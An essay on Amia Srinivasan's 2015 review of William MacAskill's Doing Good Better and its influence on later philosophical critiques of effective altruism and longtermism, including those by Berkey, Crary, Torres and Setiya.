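# The influence of Amia Srinivasan's "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" on later critiques of effective altruism and longtermism

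## What Srinivasan argued in 2015

Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* is a review essay on *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, in the London Review of Books of 24 September 2015. MacAskill was then a lecturer at Oxford and a leader of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Srinivasan, also a philosopher, later became Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory at Oxford and wrote *The Right to Sex* (2021). Philosophers were still quoting her review eight years after it appeared.

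EA was young in 2015. As graduate students, MacAskill and his friend Toby Ord had each promised to give away most of what they would ever earn, and in 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. MacAskill (2019) writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose the movement's name together on 3 December 2011. Srinivasan put the pledges to Giving What We Can at more than $400 million. A year later, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, put them at more than $780 million, from 2,014 members.

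Srinivasan spent the first third of her review explaining the method of calculation in MacAskill's book. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, or Qaly, which is one year of life in full health. If drugs raise an Aids patient's quality of life from 50 to 90 per cent for five years and then add five more years at 90 per cent, the gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 Qalys. Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 raises quality from 40 to 100 per cent for fifty years, a gain of 30 Qalys, so the cure is worth more. The giver must also ask what would have happened otherwise. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives in a career, but another doctor would have saved most of those people anyway. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for mosquito nets could save about 580 people whom nobody else would have reached. Effective altruists call the financier's path "earning to give".

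When outcomes are uncertain, MacAskill uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He advised an Oxford student who was considering a career in politics. Students like her had historically had a one in thirty chance of becoming an MP, and he used that chance and a cautious estimate of the resources an MP controls to value her attempt at £8 million. Some effective altruists apply the same method to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their interest in it grew into longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority, or the moral priority. Srinivasan never used the word "longtermism", which was not yet in wide use.

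### The objections and the concessions

Srinivasan's political objection, which academic papers call the institutional critique, is that MacAskill addresses the symptoms of global misery without examining its political and economic causes. She noted that the word "oppression" appears once in his book. She argued that his method can estimate the value of running for Parliament, but that nobody can put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different society, so the calculations favour small individual interventions that leave the rest of the world as it is. MacAskill later answered that effective altruists do work for systemic change.

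Srinivasan's numbers objection concerns existential risk. If the future might hold enormous numbers of people, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction has a greater expected value than curing cancer or preventing genocide, and speculative dangers outweigh the needs of people now alive. Without disputing the multiplication, she described its implications and trusted her readers to find them absurd.

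The self-interest objection is that calculations this flexible tend to produce the conclusions effective altruists and their donors want. Her evidence was a conference at Google's headquarters that summer, where existential risk took up much of the programme, as Dylan Matthews had reported in Vox. Technology investors were paying for research on the subject, and she asked: "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" This is a reason to check the calculations of people who benefit from the result, but it does not show that the calculations are wrong.

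Srinivasan's last objection was to impartiality: she argued that ethics cannot be done from a standpoint that belongs to nobody. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a childbirth injury, and had hugged some of the patients. He later decided against giving to the hospital's main charitable backer because he thought it was arbitrary that he had met these women and not others. Srinivasan replied that friendships and loyalties grow from such chance meetings. In her view, a person should sit with a bereaved friend because it is their friend who is suffering, regardless of whether they have already done enough good elsewhere that month. Defenders answer that EA leaves room for such attachments.

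She also conceded that nothing in EA's principles ties it to capitalism. Since effective altruists favour whatever does the most good, she wrote, they might end up supporting anti-capitalist revolution. They could count justice, dignity or self-determination among the goods they add up. They could also earn to give for radical causes, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity on MacAskill's list that gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

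These concessions narrow Srinivasan's political objection. A defender who points out that EA could in principle back a revolution is repeating something she had already granted. She objected to what the movement had done so far, and to its method, which she argued stops being informative for large questions.

### Radical or trivial

Between the self-interest objection and the impartiality objection, Srinivasan made a fifth argument, about how demanding EA is. It starts from Peter Singer's paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer compared someone who buys luxuries instead of giving to the poor abroad with someone who lets a child drown to keep their clothes clean. If distance makes no moral difference, a second pair of shoes may be hard to justify. MacAskill keeps the spirit of this argument but tells readers to begin with a tenth of their income, and says that those who give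 a lot may enjoy a "cushy lifestyle".

Srinivasan could not see how two readings of effective altruism (EA) fit together. On the first, EA demands that people do the most good possible, which is radical and would require most of its readers to overhaul their lives. On the second, it asks only that they try to make things better, which every plausible moral system and every decent person already accepts. Nobody could object to the second reading, but she found it hard to see what "fresh moral insight" it contained.

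Within days, on 21 September, a member of the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, opened a thread about the review. The member argued that Srinivasan had misread the claim, and that effective altruists hold that people should do the most good they can with a significant proportion of their resources, which in practice means more than 10 per cent.

This reply separates how much people give to help others from how much good their giving does, which the dilemma treats together. A strict utilitarian must choose both the amount and its use so as to do the most good possible. Ordinary decency requires only giving something and doing some good with it. The forum post recommends giving at least a tenth of one's resources and using them where they do the most good. MacAskill drew the same distinction in 2019, when he said that EA aims to get the most from resources already set aside,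 not to set aside as much as possible. This is a third position between Srinivasan's two, so her dilemma, as she stated it, fails.

Not every decent person already holds the third position either, because it condemns what many decent people do. Rubenstein opens with Carol Sue Snowden, an Ohio librarian who lived frugally and left more than a million dollars to her library and seven local schools. Most people would admire her, but by EA's standards she gave to the wrong place. Srinivasan's own essay provides similar evidence when she attacks MacAskill for holding that it is wrong to support a soup kitchen or a guide-dog charity merely because it is close to one's heart.

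The reply does not explain the size of *r*. Singer's argument gives no reason to stop at a tenth. Amy Berg (2024) notes that effective altruists more or less treat 10 per cent as the benchmark for counting as one of them, and that people who have reached it remain free to give to less effective causes. That is a rule for membership, and it does not explain why people should be morally required to give this much and no more.

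MacAskill's later definition avoids the problem because it doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to take part. He defines EA as two projects, which are working out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted the definition to leave out any obligation to sacrifice. There was also a practical reason to leave it out, as Giving What We Can had found that talk of "opportunity" brought in more pledges than talk of "obligation". MacAskill also considered the weaker moral claim that one has *some* reason to do as much good as possible, but rejected it as "a very weak claim, and not a very interesting one". Srinivasan had said much the same of her modest version. He instead argues that EA is distinctive for the question it addresses and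 the answers people find, so it needs no new moral principle.

Other philosophers sympathetic to the movement disagree about whether that is enough. In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, Brian Berkey (2020) points out that effective altruists criticise rich people who spend everything on themselves, and that they have no grounds for this criticism without a duty to give. He also examines Theron Pummer's compromise, under which giving is optional but anyone who gives must not choose a much worse option when the better one requires no greater sacrifice. Berkey argues that if giving up golf counts as a sacrifice, so does giving up a charity the donor cares about. The rule then applies only to donors with no attachment to their cause, such as someone who gives after seeing a well-made television advertisement. He concludes that EA has to include some unconditional obligation. In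 his view, a multi-millionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent cannot plausibly claim to be an effective altruist, however well chosen the charity, though he leaves open how much more is due.

Many effective altruists seem to agree with Berkey. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 per cent thought of EA more as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. The survey was open to anyone who wanted to answer, so the figures are only suggestive.

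In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) takes a position close to MacAskill's. He calls EA "theoretically rather tame" and claims only that joining in is morally better than not joining. He thinks it is worth defending because people rarely choose between good causes by how much good each does, and because many critics do not accept even this modest claim. In *Esoteric Altruism*, Jeff Sebo (2024) adds that EA's being a practical project may protect it from the objection that it demands too much but expose it to other objections to utilitarianism.

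A narrower version of Srinivasan's doubt therefore remains. Effective altruists who assert a duty need to explain how much it requires, and Berkey, who asserts one, does not settle the amount. Those who assert no duty can tell outsiders that giving effectively would be better, as Chappell does, but not that declining is wrong.

### First readers and later critics

The essay was circulating before its issue date. On 16 September, the Leiter Reports post *More on “effective altruism”* (2015) quoted its conclusion about the movement's individualism. *Left-wing critique of effective altruism*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the essay and added, "Not my view". MacAskill wrote a letter to the editor, which he lists beside the review in *Media Coverage* on his website.

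The response on the EA Forum was friendlier than the essay might have led readers to expect. The original poster ranked the essay among the most thoughtful outside criticisms of the movement and reported that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing. The poster admitted to a defensive first reaction but urged members to learn from her. The comments were more mixed. One member thought it was hopeless to argue with someone who rejected the movement's whole way of reasoning. Another, who described herself as a brown, female, immigrant professional in her forties, wrote that the essay echoed some of her own concerns.

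In the winter of 2016, Rubenstein reviewed MacAskill's book together with one by Singer and listed this thread among the best critical discussions of EA. One of the "more exotic causes" she attributed to the movement was preventing the "robot apocalypse". Her footnote credits Srinivasan with that phrase but not with any argument, although the two reviews share several. Both authors object that EA is individualistic and inattentive to power, and both pick out MacAskill's line about the most amazing deal you will ever see. Rubenstein cites the economist Angus Deaton for the complaint that EA offers technical answers to a political problem, which he had made in July 2015, before Srinivasan's essay appeared.

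Her review shows why it matters how a later critic is connected to the essay. One possible link is an explicit citation of Srinivasan or her essay. Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) cites her, as does MacAskill's 2019 chapter, which lists her among those who discuss the neglect of systemic change. Chappell's paper quotes her on the value of becoming a revolutionary and responds to her. Even a citation can be slight, as when Rubenstein borrows two words.

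Some authors make the same argument as Srinivasan without citing her, as Rubenstein does on politics. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the political objection was already in print when Srinivasan wrote. Deaton had made it, and Emily Clough had published "Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot" in the Boston Review in July 2015.

Srinivasan also wrote the foreword to *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), a volume of critical essays on EA that Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen. The foreword is good evidence that she and the editors knew each other's work and were willing to be published together, but it doesn't show which of them an argument came from.

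## Politics, impartiality and Alice Crary's critique

### Pricing a revolution

MacAskill could estimate the value of an Oxford student's run for Parliament at £8 million because he knew how students like her had fared before. Srinivasan asked what becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be worth, given that a revolution might make us "unrecognisably different sorts of people". She thought that effective altruists end up relying on common sense about political questions, like everyone else, and that nobody needs a sophisticated model to know that the American prison system needs fixing.

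The member who opened the EA Forum discussion of her review, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, replied that the expected value of working to change a system is the value of the changed system multiplied by the probability that your efforts bring it about. On this argument, you should work for the change if that expected value is more than you could achieve in any other way.

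The poster listed four things Srinivasan might have meant. Effective altruists might overlook how large V is because they think only about what one person can do. They might find V × P too hard to estimate and choose non-political causes instead. Political work might be right for reasons other than its consequences. Or it might do very little good in expectation when one person acts alone but a great deal when everyone acts together. The poster rejected the second possibility, since effective altruists already support causes with a low chance of success, such as preventing human extinction. But the poster called the last, a coordination problem, "the most worrying for the movement" and later commented that it needed more thought.

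The formula shows that EA allows for revolution in principle, which Srinivasan had already granted, but it doesn't supply the numbers. The poster suspected that most effective altruists avoid large political change because they are unsure whether V is large, given how badly attempts to design new economic systems have gone. If V might be negative, the answer depends on how one interprets history, and effective altruists have no special method for that.

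The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Beware Systemic Change*, quoted Srinivasan's passage on the revolutionary and thought the movement's leaders had been too quick to welcome systemic change. He argued that almost everyone wants the sick to be healed, whereas political efforts face opponents. If some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, the donations cancel out and $20 million is wasted. Alexander wrote this part as a dialogue, in which an optimist replies that effective altruists mostly lean the same way, so their money wouldn't cancel out. A pessimist answers that a united movement that picks the wrong side half the time still achieves nothing overall, and that clever people have picked very badly before. The pessimist's main example is Engels, whom Srinivasan had used as an example of earning to give for a radical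 cause, because the work he funded led to mass murder.

Alexander also worried about the movement's unity. Only 7 per cent of Americans fully supported open borders, a cause some effective altruists were promoting, so he thought campaigning for it would put off recruits. The community had also nearly split over whether to serve meat at a conference. After reading the comments, he added a note that he was no longer sure he agreed with the first part of his post. He still believed the second part, but saw it only as a drawback that other considerations might outweigh.

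He was right to doubt the first part. The risk that opposing efforts cancel out is a reason to avoid evenly matched contests, but many political causes have hardly anyone working on either side. The Engels example is better, but it also supports Srinivasan's argument. If one man's salary from a cotton firm could change billions of lives, politics matters enormously, and Engels could not have calculated in Manchester whether the change would be good.

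### The war doctor

Jeff McMahan, who held Oxford's White's Professorship of Moral Philosophy, complained in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016) that the movement's philosophical critics wrote with contempt and argued weakly. Srinivasan was one of his main examples. She had objected that effective altruists treat everyone else's behaviour as given, and he thought they were right to do so. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote, arguing that people can decide only their own actions. In his view, some people should help the poor directly while others work on institutions. He compared condemning those who help directly to condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not working to end war's causes.

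This answers a claim that Srinivasan didn't make, that reforming institutions is the only acceptable use of a person's effort. She had begun giving to GiveDirectly herself. The analogy also assumes that treating the wounded does nothing to prolong the war. Clough and Deaton had argued that aid can help prolong the problems it is meant to relieve. Charities can undermine state services that might have worked better. Aid can keep discontent low enough for a dictator to survive, and free the dictator's own revenue for weapons. At the end of the same article, McMahan called their criticisms "quite forceful". He therefore rejected the political objection when philosophers made it on principle, but took it seriously as a claim about the effects of aid.

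Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, built a fuller defence on the same lines. He argued that no version of the political objection is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. Critics who accept that the chance of success bears on what a person should do are disagreeing with effective altruists about what works, while those who deny it hold a view that is hard to believe. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that if millions of people were already working together to reform global economic institutions, one more person might well do the most good by joining them. As things are, that person must compare a campaign that will probably fail with bed nets that reliably prevent malaria. He added that political work and giving are both valuable, and that morality may require both.

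Berkey also raised a difficulty that Srinivasan's essay does not resolve. Effective altruists who work on existential risk accept a small chance of an enormous benefit, and so do revolutionaries. A critic who finds work on existential risk misguided needs a principled reason to rank revolution above both preventing extinction and distributing bed nets. Srinivasan could reply that she never proposed multiplying probabilities by benefits, and that existing injustice is a surer guide than a hypothetical catastrophe. She would still have to explain why a very uncertain remedy for a known evil deserves the effort.

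Berkey is right about the core commitments. He even allows that they might require effective altruists to spend most of their time on institutional reform. But he concedes that the movement's publicity tends to suggest otherwise, and a defence of EA's principles does not answer Srinivasan's complaint about its practice and methods.

The complaint about ignoring institutions is older than Clough's and Deaton's articles. McMahan points out that Martha Nussbaum had made it against the philosopher Peter Unger, also in the London Review of Books, almost two decades earlier. Berkey finds an early version in a 2002 article by Paul Gomberg. Srinivasan may have contributed the example of anti-capitalist revolution. Berkey says he uses it because several critics discuss it favourably, and he cites her essay in at least eleven of his notes.

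### Acting together

The philosopher Alexander Dietz tried to show that the fault does lie in EA's principles. He imagined two people, each of whom wants to do the most good and must choose between two projects, A and B. The table gives the total good they produce in his game and in a later variant.

| What they choose | Dietz's game | Broi's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 | 2 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 1 |
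| One chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0.6 |

If both are choosing B, neither can do more good by switching alone, but together they do half the good they could. Dietz concluded that effective altruists need to recognise obligations they have as a group.

Antonin Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that the problem arises in practice. Two altruists who understand the game, and trust each other to understand it, will probably both choose A without any extra principle. If one misreads the situation, an extra principle won't help. Real people can also talk first, and have a reason to if they want to do the most good. Dietz had suggested Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign as a possible case of project A, but an additional donor to such a well-funded campaign slightly raises its chance of winning, whatever other donors do.

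Broi's answer also eases the forum poster's worry, which was compared to a prisoner's dilemma, where the players want different things. People who share a goal have an easier task, but they must still agree about the facts, and Broi notes that effective altruists often disagree about politics.

Broi then turned from the movement's principles to its working assumptions. Effective altruists usually expect diminishing returns, where each extra pound spent on a problem achieves less than the last. They therefore look for neglected problems and do the cheap, easy things first. Some political changes may instead produce little until the effort passes a threshold. In his variant of the game, one person working on B achieves 0.6 and two achieve 1, while A yields nothing unless both work on it. Someone who expects diminishing returns will underrate A, or never consider it because it takes more resources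 than one person has.

He doesn't claim that any project like A exists. He also admits that when nobody knows where the threshold lies, the expected return on each extra pound may diminish after all. Still, this version of the political objection has the advantage that people can check it by asking whether EA's researchers ever assess projects that would produce results only with many times the usual budget.

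Timothy Syme, another philosopher, recast the objection as one about evidence. In his view, effective altruists undervalue the speculative study of whole societies, and so may support charities that help preserve the system that makes people poor. This is possible, but at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 to save a life with bed nets, a gift of a million dollars saves about 290 people. A critic who says that such a gift does more harm than good needs to show how it helps preserve the system, and that the resulting harm outweighs the good of saving those lives.

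### One's own point of view

McMahan thought that critics such as Srinivasan were repeating the arguments of Bernard Williams, the English philosopher who attacked utilitarianism in the 1970s. Williams held that people who view their own lives impartially lose touch with the projects and attachments that make those lives worth living. Srinivasan never names Williams, but she makes the same point with her example of the bereaved friend.

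McMahan replied first that refuting utilitarianism would not refute EA. Singer and Unger had both argued from ordinary moral intuitions, such as the one about the drowning child, and critics needed to show what was wrong with those arguments. He then argued that the appeal to one's own point of view has an implication hardly anyone would accept. If having your own life and projects excuses you from saving a stranger, it should also excuse you for killing her when killing her matters as much to your projects as avoiding the sacrifice needed to save her.

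The argument works against someone who thinks that a project's importance justifies whatever serves it, but Srinivasan had said something different. In a passage that McMahan quotes, she moves from the friend to subprime mortgages, which a person shouldn't sell "even if the good effects would outweigh the bad", because it matters what you do with your life. Someone who believes this has a stricter rule against killing than a utilitarian does. Many people also think that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save, and they can let personal projects limit only the duty to save. McMahan would first have to persuade them that the two duties are equally strong.

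The forum poster replied more plainly that effective altruists don't aim to spend all their time helping others, so they can sit with a grieving friend. Srinivasan had anticipated this reply, since in her view good done elsewhere has nothing to do with the reason to stay. But effective altruists can agree with her if EA governs only the part of life that a person sets aside for doing good, because friendship can then supply its own reasons in the rest.

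That reply does not apply to the fistula hospital, because MacAskill was deciding where to send money he had already set aside for charity. He thought that favouring the women he had met would be unfair to people he could help more. Srinivasan asked whether it wasn't equally unfair that these women had a condition too costly to be "worth" funding. She makes it plausible that meeting someone gives you a reason to help them, but MacAskill's position is stronger because she does not show that this reason justifies helping fewer people when their needs are equally great.

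### Crary's three steps

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, wrote *Against 'Effective Altruism'* after a meeting of animal advocates in Miami in February 2020. Many of them told her that effective altruists had disparaged their work and cost them funding. Her article combines the political objection with the objection to impartiality to argue that effective altruists cannot answer the political one by including more in their calculations.

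Crary begins with the political objection, for which she credits Clough and Deaton especially. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates charities by EA's methods. For 2019, it gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two aimed to change the system. The group explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term effects. Crary sees a bias towards whatever is easiest to measure, which may strengthen the industry. Berkey, Sebo and Singer had replied to this kind of criticism that effective altruists can also assess collective action and look for better ways to measure it. Crary grants that they are partly right.

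Her second step is the impartiality objection, which she calls the philosophical critique. Effective altruists had read Williams as defending personal integrity even when it means doing the wrong thing, and found that self-indulgent. Crary thinks the problem is instead that a person who tries to judge from no particular point of view cannot see what matters. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century and allowed for the idea that values are real features of the world which only someone with the right sensitivity can recognise. On Foot's view, benevolence is one part of morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed, so nothing morally worse has happened when justice requires an act that produces less welfare. Crary concludes that it makes no sense to rank all actions by which does the "most good".

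She then combines the two. Political movements try to change the norms by which people live, and in her view nobody can understand those norms from a neutral standpoint. If so, Berkey's remedy fails, because effective altruists who added political campaigns to their calculations would still be unable to judge them. Their preference for simple, measurable projects would then be part of their approach, and better measurement wouldn't remove it.

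Crary cites Srinivasan's essay three times. She lists it among critiques of EA that refer to Williams, although the essay only resembles his work. She also cites it, with an article by Lisa Herzog, for the point that EA "demands the wrong things". Srinivasan was writing about the sacrifice of attachments and loyalties, but Crary attaches the citation to her own stronger claim that the impartial standpoint hides what matters morally. Finally, she quotes Srinivasan's remark that EA was a homogenous movement of middle-class white men, and argues that the diversity efforts which followed could not make room for feminist and anti-colonial thinkers who reject EA's framework. In her final note she thanks Srinivasan, among others, for discussions of the subject over several years. Crary's argument from Foot and Murdoch, however, goes well beyond anything in the essay.

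The combined argument works only for readers who accept Crary's account of value, which many philosophers reject. Even on that account, much of EA is still defensible. Crary agrees that it is sometimes right to pursue other people's well-being, and that it then makes sense to speak of better and worse outcomes. Someone choosing between two malaria charities can therefore ask which saves more people without ranking every action on one scale. Her argument is more damaging to effective altruists who claim to compare bed nets with a campaign for land rights, where people disagree about what counts as success.

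### Judging the movement by its effects

Many contributors to *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* describe experiences like those Crary heard about in Miami. The volume also has a coda on longtermism, a subject Crary returned to in her own article the same year. In her foreword, Srinivasan proposes to judge EA as an "actually existing social formation". She thinks critics should look at what a movement does, including whom it empowers and whom it silences, as well as at how its members describe it.

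This gives the political objection a better basis than the 2015 essay did. Defenders had spent years showing that EA's principles allow for political change. Srinivasan could now accept that and still question where EA's money went.

Chappell, reviewing the volume, objected that it never weighs the harms it describes against the gains. Srinivasan's own standard supports him, since anyone who judges a movement by its effects has to count the good ones. An animal sanctuary that lost its funding has a real grievance, but we can't know whether the money was better spent elsewhere without asking what it did for animals there. Crary might refuse the comparison, because she rejects the idea of a single scale. Yet in her 2021 article she calls Singer's impact "in large part a damaging one", and she can't support that verdict without weighing the damage against the good.

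## Future people, AI risk and the critics of longtermism

The calculation behind Srinivasan's numbers objection comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵² human lives of ordinary length (a 1 followed by 52 zeros), most of them lived by minds running on computers. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and that someone could reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

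10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

which is 10²¹ times a billion lives. Srinivasan gave the answer as "a hundred billion times", which is only 10¹¹. The slip is Bostrom's, and she repeated it. On the EA Forum, a reader who couldn't reproduce his result asked for help in the thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another member confirmed that he had made the gain ten billion times too small. The error leaves the structure of the argument intact, since the correct figure favours preventing extinction even more.

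Srinivasan chose the more extravagant of two calculations that Bostrom gives together. She pointed out that its figure of 10⁵² future lives assumes interstellar travel and the uploading of minds, so a reader might dismiss the whole argument as science fiction. Critics also have to answer Bostrom's other calculation, which assumes neither. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

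Bostrom also stated his assumptions, which Srinivasan left out. He assumed that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. He offered prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb for people acting from impersonal concern for humanity. But he drew practical advice from it, warning that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Srinivasan was therefore right to treat the calculation as guidance for donors.

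### Émile Torres and the charge of atrocity

In 2021 Émile Torres, an intellectual historian who had been a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published essays against longtermism in Current Affairs and Aeon. In the first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres quotes the same sentence of Bostrom's and complains that longtermism tells wealthy people "exactly what they want to hear". Srinivasan had said that EA's model could be used "to tell us exactly what we want to hear".

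Torres does not mention her in that essay and, judging by the figures, seems to have worked from Bostrom directly. Srinivasan wrote of 10⁵² people, whereas Torres writes of 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, mistaking Bostrom's count of years of life for a count of lives. The phrase about what people want to hear is common enough that the two writers could have reached it separately.

One of Torres's examples is a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting ten billion people in the far future. This choice involves no tiny probabilities, and Torres believes that people matter equally whenever they live, so it is hard to see why we shouldn't help the larger group. A more troubling example offers two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point. The philosopher Hilary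 Greaves and MacAskill had treated these as equal in value. Torres objects that bringing people into existence is not the same as saving them.

Srinivasan had accused effective altruists of neglecting people who need help now. Torres adds that longtermism could excuse killing them, and asks whether any means would be off-limits if the goal were a nearly infinite amount of future value. Torres cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who had worried about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously, and notes that Bostrom himself has kept preemptive violence and global surveillance among the options. Torres also argues that the "potential" longtermists want to protect is a particular future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and live in computer simulations, whereas Srinivasan mentions uploading minds to computers only as an assumption behind an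 estimate.

Torres later extended the criticism to EA itself, which a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, presents as a danger alongside longtermism. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres then wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), whose title abbreviates seven movements, from transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings through technology) to longtermism. Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics and argue that their ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence. Srinivasan had made a different complaint, that fear of AI would take money from malaria nets.

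Avital Balwit, a longtermist who is not a utilitarian, answered the two 2021 essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, on the EA Forum. She accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be our first four priorities, but omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next line, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. The omitted words matter when judging Bostrom, but they don't change his advice to donors.

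Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis is a harder case. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more. Torres connected this to white supremacy. Balwit replied that Beckstead was comparing effects on future generations, that he valued the lives themselves equally, and that other things are not equal, since donations go much further in poor countries. While writing the thesis, on about $20,000 a year, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. This is a good defence of Beckstead, but his reasoning still implies that if the long-term effects of saving a life matter most, where to save lives depends on a guess about who will contribute more to the future.

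Balwit replied to the charge about atrocities that longtermists had raised the danger themselves. Bostrom was among the first to warn against simply following expected value, and many longtermists give weight to several moral theories at once, which discourages extreme acts. She added that Häggström supports longtermism and resents how critics use his remark. A firm rule against killing answers Torres's charge, as long as people keep to it, but not Srinivasan's, because a donor who funds AI research instead of malaria nets violates nobody's rights.

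### Singer's doubts

Peter Singer, whose 1972 paper inspired EA, shared some of Torres's fear. Torres notes that Singer called Bostrom's phrase about frittering money away "harsh language" in his 2015 book on the movement. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer credited Torres with the point that existential risk can make every other problem seem almost insignificant. He compared this danger to that of Marxism. Marx never imagined that a regime would terrorise its people in his name, but his vision of history's goal gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for doing so.

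Singer recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He wrote that if we are living at a decisive moment in history, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the outcome as anything else, and if we aren't, it will have been worth doing anyway. One Forum member thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty would reduce existential risk as well as research aimed at reducing it. Another said that the comparison with Marx would have counted equally against the young Singer, since someone might have used the suffering of billions of farmed animals to justify violence.

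The first of these replies is the more damaging. Singer can avoid choosing between present and future people only if the same projects happen to help both, and he gives no evidence that they do. He still helps Srinivasan's case, because he rejects her objection to impartiality but is also unwilling to accept what the numbers imply.

### Whether extra lives make the world better

The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2022) looked for a false premise. *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, starts from modest figures. If humanity lasts another million years, as a typical mammalian species does, with a tenth of today's population, there will be about 8 trillion more people. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction then saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should prefer it to saving a million people today. Setiya grants that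 effective altruists respect rights and need not be utilitarians. But they accept this kind of arithmetic for the part of their resources they give away.

Setiya objects that the arithmetic counts creating a happy person as a benefit. Many people think that we should make people's lives go well, but that adding more people doesn't in itself make the world better, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. If it is correct, the 8 trillion lives don't belong in the sum, and small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else. People who will exist whatever we do still count, so on Setiya's view we still have strong reasons to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

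Bostrom's article contains a famous argument for the other side from Derek Parfit, the philosopher who founded the modern study of population ethics. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because only the third outcome ends human history. Balwit asks readers to picture the world a thousand years after each war. Descendants of the survivors of the first war are again making music and falling in love, while nobody is alive after the second. Readers who find the second picture much worse, and not only because of the additional deaths, are not neutral about whether people exist.

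Neutrality also leads to a puzzle. Suppose adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and adding the same person with an even better life also leaves its value unchanged. The two additions should then be equally valuable, yet the second is plainly better for that person. Defenders of neutrality can avoid this problem, but only by complicating the intuition. MacAskill accepts that neutrality would weaken the case for preventing extinction, but says the case for other longtermist work, such as improving institutions that will last, would remain.

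Setiya therefore supplies the argument that Srinivasan's objection lacked, but that argument depends on a disputed theory. Readers who share Srinivasan's sense that the conclusion is absurd can now say which step to reject.

Alice Crary thought this conceded too much. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she calls Setiya's critique "insightful, though not critical enough". On her account, longtermists add to EA the claims that we live at a uniquely important time and that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Singer would drop both claims and keep a form of EA concerned with the future. Crary replies, much as she argued in her earlier article, that people who judge from no particular standpoint cannot recognise injustice, whether its victims live now or later. She regards the debate over neutrality as empty, and would dissolve its puzzles rather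 than try to solve them.

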